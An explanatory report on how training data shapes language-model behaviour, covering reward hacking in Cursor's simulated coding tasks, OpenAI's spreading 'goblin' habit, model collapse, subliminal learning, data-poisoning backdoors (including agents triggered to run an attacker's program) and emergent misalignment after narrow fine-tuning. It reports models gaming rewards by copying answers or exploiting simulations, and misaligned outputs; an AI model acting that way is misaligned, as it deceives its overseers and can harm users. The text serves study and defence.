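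Simulations have weaknesses that live use lacks. In one early run described in *Maco-RL*, 43 per cent of the successful attempts on one set of coding tasks had copied the solution from files left in the simulated project. A real user's project seldom contains the answer to the user's request. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulated one to get more reward. He was speaking in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

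Jackson and colleagues themselves say that improving the reward makes a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", and the argument depends on that condition. The reward did not meet it in either of Composer's failures. A user whose task ended in a broken call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the annoyance did not affect the training. Users could also see the needless questions, but Cursor discovered the pattern by monitoring the editing rate. Complaints expose cheating only if they count in the reward or somebody at the company looks for them.

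Live feedback also depends on users noticing the fault. They soon find out that a program doesn't run, but an edit with a security hole can stay in the code for months and count as a success. Subtle steering, like that of the booking model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, is just as hard to spot. Live feedback is therefore best at catching failures that users can check quickly. Most of Composer's interactions are short enough for users to give feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, with users giving feedback less often but on finished work.

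Cursor still uses simulation. It trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model also received written feedback during this training, for example after an incorrect tool call. Cursor applies this feedback only to the turn it concerns, so that the model can learn from the bad call without being penalized for the rest of the run.

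## A rewarded habit that spread through recycled outputs

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not look alarming at the time, but later models mentioned the creatures even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality. The habit spread to the model's other answers and then, through recycled outputs, into the training data of a later model.

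### Where the goblins came from

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including "Nerdy", which used a system prompt to make it a playful and enthusiastic mentor. When creature mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. On average, a response with Nerdy had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as one without it.

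The prompt explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher, though nobody had intended this. A goblin metaphor is presumably an easy way to sound playful, and the reward favoured it much as a reward model can come to favour long answers.

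OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if answers mentioning goblins went from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 with the prompt, they might go from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that raises the odds of a word in one setting can raise them in another.

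The habit then spread through fine-tuning data, which often includes answers that a model wrote during earlier training. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, and a model trained on them learns to treat the word as part of a normal good answer, even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many answers like these in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

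OpenAI's evidence for both steps is good but incomplete. Something else in training could have raised the two rates together, and OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward. It also does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the recycled answers.

### Why some habits spread and others stay put

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied the goblin case experimentally. They fine-tuned copies of two small open models to mention goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, then tested each copy under the other prompts. They did the same for sycophancy, reward hacking and short reasoning, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when models learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but hardly spread when they learned it under some of the others.

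Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no added system prompt. The further a prompt moved it, the more closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so that training that changes the persona changes behaviour under all of them.

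They then used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, and afterwards taught it a new behaviour under the playful prompt. For sycophancy, the gap between the rate under the playful prompt and the average rate under other prompts shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, so the behaviour was much less confined to the playful prompt. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

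Developers can also try to stop the spread, as Zhao and colleagues did by adding a penalty during training for moving away from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut the rate of reward hacking from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The experiments make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but don't confirm it, because the models were small (4 and 8 billion parameters) and most of the experiments used fixed examples instead of a reward.

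### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 missed them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered out training examples containing creature words. Its investigation had identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees noticed how often the model mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording, which forbids any mention of goblins or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted a document on the code-sharing site GitHub, and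 according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* it appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which is still in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

### Models trained on the text of other models

OpenAI chose to reuse its models' answers, but generated text also enters training data unintentionally, through the web. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such habits. One study it cites estimates that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with language models. Another suggests that preference training is a plausible source of the models' overused words, though the mechanism is unsettled.

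Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for what happens when each model learns mainly from the output of the one before. Early on, a model loses rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. Later it converges on a distribution that looks little like the original, often with far less variety.

Sampling alone can cause the early loss. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If it does, a model that perfectly reproduces the sample's frequencies will never write the phrase, and neither will any model trained only on that model's output. Each generation can lose more phrases and cannot recover those already lost. Imperfect models also add errors, such as giving some probability to sentences that nobody would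 write.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They then measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Over further generations trained without any original text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance worsened only slightly.

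The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also began to include passages the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

The method probably exaggerated the damage. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare ones before the next model trains on the text. Every generation except the first also trained on its predecessor's text with little or no original data, whereas the human text already on the web stays available after new models are released.

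### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when generated data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. An average illustrates the difference. An analyst takes 100 measurements of a quantity, each with variance 1, so their average has an expected squared error of 0.01. The analyst then draws 100 artificial measurements from a bell curve centred on that average and estimates the quantity again.

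If the artificial measurements replace the old ones, every round adds a fresh error of 0.01 to those already there, and after n rounds the error is 0.01 × n. If the analyst keeps everything, the new measurements in round n make up only 1/n of the collection. Their random error moves the estimate by 1/n as much, and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. The total is

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

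which never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error.

| Round | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger artificial sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0150 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0293 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.0519 | 0.0163 |

In the middle column, the analyst throws away the old data but draws 100 × n artificial measurements in round n, so the collection is as large as when everything is kept. The error grows more slowly but without limit. The original measurements therefore matter for what they contain, not only because they make the collection bigger.

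Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression and then looked for it in neural networks. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. The error rose at every model size when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. Models that generate molecular structures behaved similarly. In models that generate faces, the error still rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses vanished from the pictures.

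In the table, the analyst who keeps everything avoids collapse but always does worse than one who stops at the first 100 measurements, because the artificial measurements contain no new information about the quantity. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the similar point that a model trained on accumulated generated data can be worse than one trained purely on real data.

The reassuring result also depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for the goblins. In the example, the artificial measurements scatter evenly around the latest estimate. But suppose a reward pushes each new batch upwards by the same amount d. With replacement, the estimate is off by 9d after ten rounds. With accumulation, it is off by d × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or 1.9d, after ten rounds and by 4.2d after a hundred. The error grows slowly but without limit. Keeping the old data would slow the growth of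 a habit that developers keep rewarding, but would not by itself stop it.

### How much generated text is safe

Recent experiments with larger models are fairly encouraging about a single round of training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text (text written by another model). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training only on ordinary ones. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 per cent.

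Invented textbooks were less useful than rephrased pages. Training on them alone gave a clearly higher error, and so did a mixture that was two thirds textbooks. A mixture that was one third textbooks did better than plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens. A rephrased page keeps the content its human author wrote, which may be why it is safer, while an invented textbook gets much more of its content from the generating model. Rephrasings by a model with 8 billion parameters were better than those by one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion brought no further improvement.

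*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) examined models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters trained on up to 50 per cent synthetic data, and described shares of 10 to 20 per cent as well within the safe range. It reported that the safe share rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, whereas Kang and colleagues found larger models somewhat less tolerant of a high synthetic share. The two studies used different measures, and neither included a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

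The safe share also depends on what counts as harm. Kang and colleagues judged their models by prediction error on ordinary text. A model that mentions a goblin in one answer in a few hundred would score almost exactly the same as a model that never does, so a mixture that seems safe by this measure can still transmit the habit.

### Selecting outputs with a verifier

Developers usually recycle only the outputs that satisfy a verifier, such as a person, a grammar checker or a stronger model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this filtering over many rounds of retraining. Their image generator was first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own unfiltered images, its digits had degenerated badly. When a verifier removed the poor images, the digits grew sharper, until they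 looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

The improvement comes from the verifier. Each acceptance or rejection adds a little information about real digits that was not in the 500 images. Relying on the verifier also limits the method. Yi and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the retrained model converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges, but not the result. Unless the verifier is unbiased, early gains level off and may reverse.

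The average of the 100 measurements, for example, has a typical error of 0.1. Repeated filtering eventually improves the estimate if the verifier's value for the quantity is off by 0.05, but worsens it if that value is off by 0.2. As with the shifted measurements, the more real data there is, the smaller the bias must be for filtering to help.

A verifier that gave higher scores to playful metaphors would have made OpenAI's problem worse. OpenAI does not say how it chose the answers it reused, but a check for correctness or helpfulness would not have rejected a good answer for mentioning a goblin.

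### Traits that pass through numbers

Training examples can be harmful even when they contain none of the keywords a filter looks for, as Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

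Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the two models had started from independent random weights. Their theory explains both results. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how outputs on number prompts respond to changes in the weights. The student starts at the base model, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher's numbers also moves the student, at least slightly, towards the weights that give the teacher its preference for cats. The argument fails for an unrelated model because the same Δ would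 have a different effect there.

Later work has loosened the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with hundreds of combinations of small models and training settings. They counted a run as a clear case if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had learned from a teacher with no preference.

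| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these counts is far above chance, so a shared base model is not necessary. It still makes a large difference when the student learns from number sequences. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for teachers and students from the same model.

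Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Their strongest transfer between different models often required such long training that the student's general language ability suffered. Nearly all this work concerns favourite animals, which are easy to count but may not behave like more serious traits.

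### What a keyword filter leaves behind

No single number in these sequences is suspicious, so there is no word for a filter to find. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number had appeared. Students trained on these still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original preference in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The effect therefore depends sometimes on the order of the numbers and sometimes on their frequencies.

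Filtering the text protects even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In those experiments, the student wrote the text itself and the researchers screened out every mention of the animal. The teacher could still assign a high probability to "bear" where the student had written something else. Removing animal names from the calculation cut the transfer sharply, though not completely when teacher and student were the same model.

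OpenAI's problem was easier to filter because it was a visible word. Deleting the examples that contain "goblin" removes those that teach the habit most directly. But the remaining answers may come from the same model that acquired the habit. Developers who recycle outputs usually train a close relative of the model that wrote them, and subliminal learning from text is strongest between close relatives. Nobody has shown that the goblin habit spreads this way. OpenAI's account also doesn't cover any model trained on the filtered data, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked.

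A developer who suspects hidden transfer can filter by origin, discarding everything the affected model wrote during the period in question. This removes more data, including many good answers, but nobody has to guess which words carry the habit. Testing the teacher first helps less than one might expect. Tang and colleagues found that writing the teacher's training documents in the first person gave it a stronger preference for bears, but it passed on less of that preference.

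## Poisoned data: from the Tay chatbot to 250 planted documents

Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike the goblin habit, which entered OpenAI's training data by accident. Systems that learn from the public are easy to poison. The best-known early case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users turned abusive within a day, although it is less clearly a case of poisoning than people often assume.

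### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website told visitors that the chatbot got smarter the more they chatted with it. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says the company expected Tay to improve through contact with more people. Microsoft had built filters into Tay and run user studies and stress tests, but within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had overlooked.

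He did not say what the vulnerability was. Some of the offensive tweets only repeated what users had told Tay to say, which a chatbot can do without learning anything. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive messages of its own. Those messages may have come from training on users' tweets, from the conversation at the time, or from Tay's original training text, and Microsoft's statement does not establish which. Tay therefore shows that some people will attack a public chatbot for fun, but not that their messages changed what it had learned.

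Spam filters are a clearer case because they learn from users' reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammers routinely reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

### Poisoned text on the public web

Some opponents of AI now poison training data openly. Poison Fountain, a service released in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can serve its output to the crawlers that collect pages for AI training. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 of its documents by hand and found invented facts, faulty logic or misused programming tools in 68 per cent of them.

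Ordinary filters removed little of the service's code. When Zhang and colleagues ran it through the public filters built for the StarCoder2 coding model, 93.6 per cent passed, compared with 95.0 per cent of unfiltered code from GitHub. These filters check a document's form, not whether it is correct. The researchers also tested text from a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share that passed from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent.

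Some of this material has already reached training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. These are tiny amounts, and the study did not test whether they changed any model.

Propagandists can reach training data without owning a website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted by bots would end up in a language model's training text. They posted nothing on live sites, and instead replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages. About 3.4 per cent of crawled pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted ones, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters for the open dataset Dolma 3. The chance that a planted comment reaches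 the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent of all crawled pages. That sounds small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block bots in ways that a stored page does not reveal. The filters were not much good at telling planted comments from real ones, since pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2 per cent).

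Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted comments favouring one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When trained without these comments, the largest model preferred that company in 52.5 per cent of test questions. This rose to 63.7 per cent when the comments made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, and to 71.5 per cent when they made up 0.1 per cent.

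### The 250-document study

Until recently, most researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

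The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here the trigger was a phrase, after which the model was meant to write gibberish. Otherwise it was meant to behave normally. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models trained on between 6 and 260 billion tokens.

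The researchers measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 means the text has noticeably degraded. One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably produce the backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size. The values in the table's last column are approximate because they were read from Anthropic's published charts.

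| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor was no weaker. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of planted documents, most consistently when the training data contained 500 of them.

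### Why clean text did not dilute the poison

In the example of the 20 correct and 80 shifted measurements, more correct ones would have reduced the bias, because every measurement counted towards the same average. A backdoor is different, because clean text gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger. A very simple language model might predict the next word by counting what came after the same phrase in training. If the trigger occurs only in the 250 planted documents, gibberish follows it every time, whether the rest of the training text has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

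The counting model would learn the backdoor from one document, but the real networks that Souly and colleagues trained needed more than 100. The researchers suggest that a network has to go through a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples. This would explain why, in another experiment, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each update contained more of them. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

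For other behaviours, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

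### When the share of poison matters

If clean text fails to dilute a backdoor because it never includes the trigger, it should better dilute poison meant to change ordinary behaviour. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this by extending the subliminal learning experiments from number sequences to ordinary instructions. A teacher model, told to love a target such as Catholicism, wrote short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed all references to the target before training other models on the answers. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as one with twice as many of each, which kept the poisoned share at 40 per cent.

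General damage to a model's writing also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted

Δ = Cεᵃ,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. In a simple theory, a would be 2. A small share of poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to the influence of rare examples. Either way, more clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage. A developer who measures only general quality could conclude that a huge dataset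 is safe while a backdoor in it works perfectly.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Anthropic describes the gibberish backdoor as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a more harmful behaviour, but not larger models. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

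The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

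| Parameters | File path, one attempt | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean text and poison. The results varied widely between runs, from 24 to 84 per cent for the middle-sized model with the file path.

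This attack used far more than 250 documents. Based on the lower-dose runs, its 0.1 per cent dose was about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the backdoor never worked in one run at each of the three model sizes. When they planted 2,500, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of prompts containing the rare string. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour and is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model.

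It is also unclear whether clean text dilutes this more complex backdoor. With 50,000 planted documents and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 20.8 per cent of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The drop suggests dilution, especially as the larger model should have been more vulnerable, but each figure comes from a single run, and differences between runs could explain much of the gap.

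### Whether later training removes it

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, although clean data mixed in with the poison had not prevented it. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning made the backdoor work more often. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 30.2 per cent of the file-path prompts. Fine-tuning raised this to 92.0 per cent, and later training hardly changed it. The pretrained model had apparently learned the association but not yet the format in which an agent issues commands, so testing only that model would have understated the danger.

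Other poisoning weakens with further training on clean data. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning cut the shift in their largest model's brand preference from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points, though smaller models kept more of the effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples planted a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time, and that clean preference training then switched it off. No single explanation covers all these results. Clean fine-tuning can correct a brand preference because it affects ordinary answers, whereas clean data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger. That difference does not explain why preference training removed one backdoor and left another intact.

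### How much poison a filter has to catch

A filter does not have to catch every planted document, but an attacker can counter it by planting more. Suppose that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and 100 are not. A filter that removes 80 per cent of planted documents stops an attacker who plants 500, because only 100 remain. If the attacker plants 50,000, the same filter leaves 10,000, and the developer would need one that removes 99.8 per cent to get down to 100.

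Outlier removal discards examples that look unlike the rest. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* tested it on a system that recognises spoken commands, where the attacker had added a sound such as a clap or a whistle to some recordings. The filter usually removed over 98 per cent of the poisoned recordings and never more than 8 per cent of the good ones. When the defender could assume that the attack targeted only one command, it usually discarded less than 0.5 per cent of the good recordings. However, a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough for the attack to work. In one test, a filter that removed 99 per cent of the poisoned recordings still left 54.

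Planted text can look much more ordinary than a recording with a clap in it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned question-and-answer pairs that resembled normal examples on the same subject. The researchers set three anomaly detectors to flag 2 per cent of the data, which was the poisoned share of the original mixture. Most versions caught none of the poison, and the best missed most of it. A real defender would be worse off, because some outlier methods require a rough estimate of how much poison there is or knowledge of which category it targets, as *BhashaGuard* (2026) points out.

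Draganov and colleagues gave the defender still more help by telling a language model exactly how their attack worked and having it remove suspicious examples. In another test, a model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. It also worked between unrelated models, where the earlier number experiments had produced much weaker effects. After training on answers written by a Gemma model, a Qwen model gave Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96 per cent of its answers to the relevant questions, but gave Catholicism in only 12 per cent when that was the target. A model trained on clean answers never gave either.

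However, the attacker in the main experiments supplied the entire fine-tuning dataset. This requires much more access than planting a few hundred web pages, and a developer can guard against the attack by not taking a whole dataset from a supplier it has no reason to trust.

### Checking sources and waiting

Source checks filter documents by where they came from, so they can exclude poisoned text even when it reads normally. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. This would also discard genuine discussion, including corrections and answers from people with first-hand knowledge. A developer who accepts text only from trusted publishers loses far more, and the loss is likely to be worst in languages with little text online.

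Attackers can respond by targeting the trusted sources. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. They also showed that attackers could buy expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to. Checking the pages when such a dataset is compiled does not protect a developer who downloads them later, because their contents may have changed.

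Developers can also wait before using new data. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier, though they have not tested this. A delay gives moderators time to delete spam and gives a company time to notice a sudden burst of false reports. But it also makes the training data less current, which is a serious drawback for a system like Cursor's that trains on live use. Waiting helps only if somebody notices the poison in the meantime, and a patient attacker can post inconspicuous text early and leave it there.

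### Looking for a backdoor after training

A developer can also test the finished model without losing any training data. Anthropic argues that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. But ordinary tests are not enough. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and never ran the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary requests.

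Draganov and colleagues tried more targeted audits: automated interviews, direct questions about the model's favourite things, and unfinished sentences about its loyalties for it to complete. These sometimes revealed tampering but worked less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a password. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences applied after training generally need access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data, so a customer who can only send the model questions cannot use most of them.

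For agents, Hu and colleagues consider checking each action before it runs more practical. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. They slow the agent down and don't protect against a model that merely recommends one company's aircraft over another's.

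## Narrow bad examples that change a model broadly

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can do much wider damage than poisoned documents, which usually teach a model one bad response to one trigger. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They named this broad bad behaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment" and later published their findings in *Nature*.

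### Insecure code and two controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked it for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that "Humans should be enslaved by AI". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

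The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model predicts the example answers, so it can fall while answers on every other subject get worse. Betley and colleagues tested for this with eight open questions, such as which historical figures the model would invite to dinner. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that tests several remedies, reports that about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

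The effect is easy to reproduce. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models all became less aligned after training on the insecure code. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none of it, so fine-tuning in general is not the cause. Domingues and colleagues warn, however, that the measured rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

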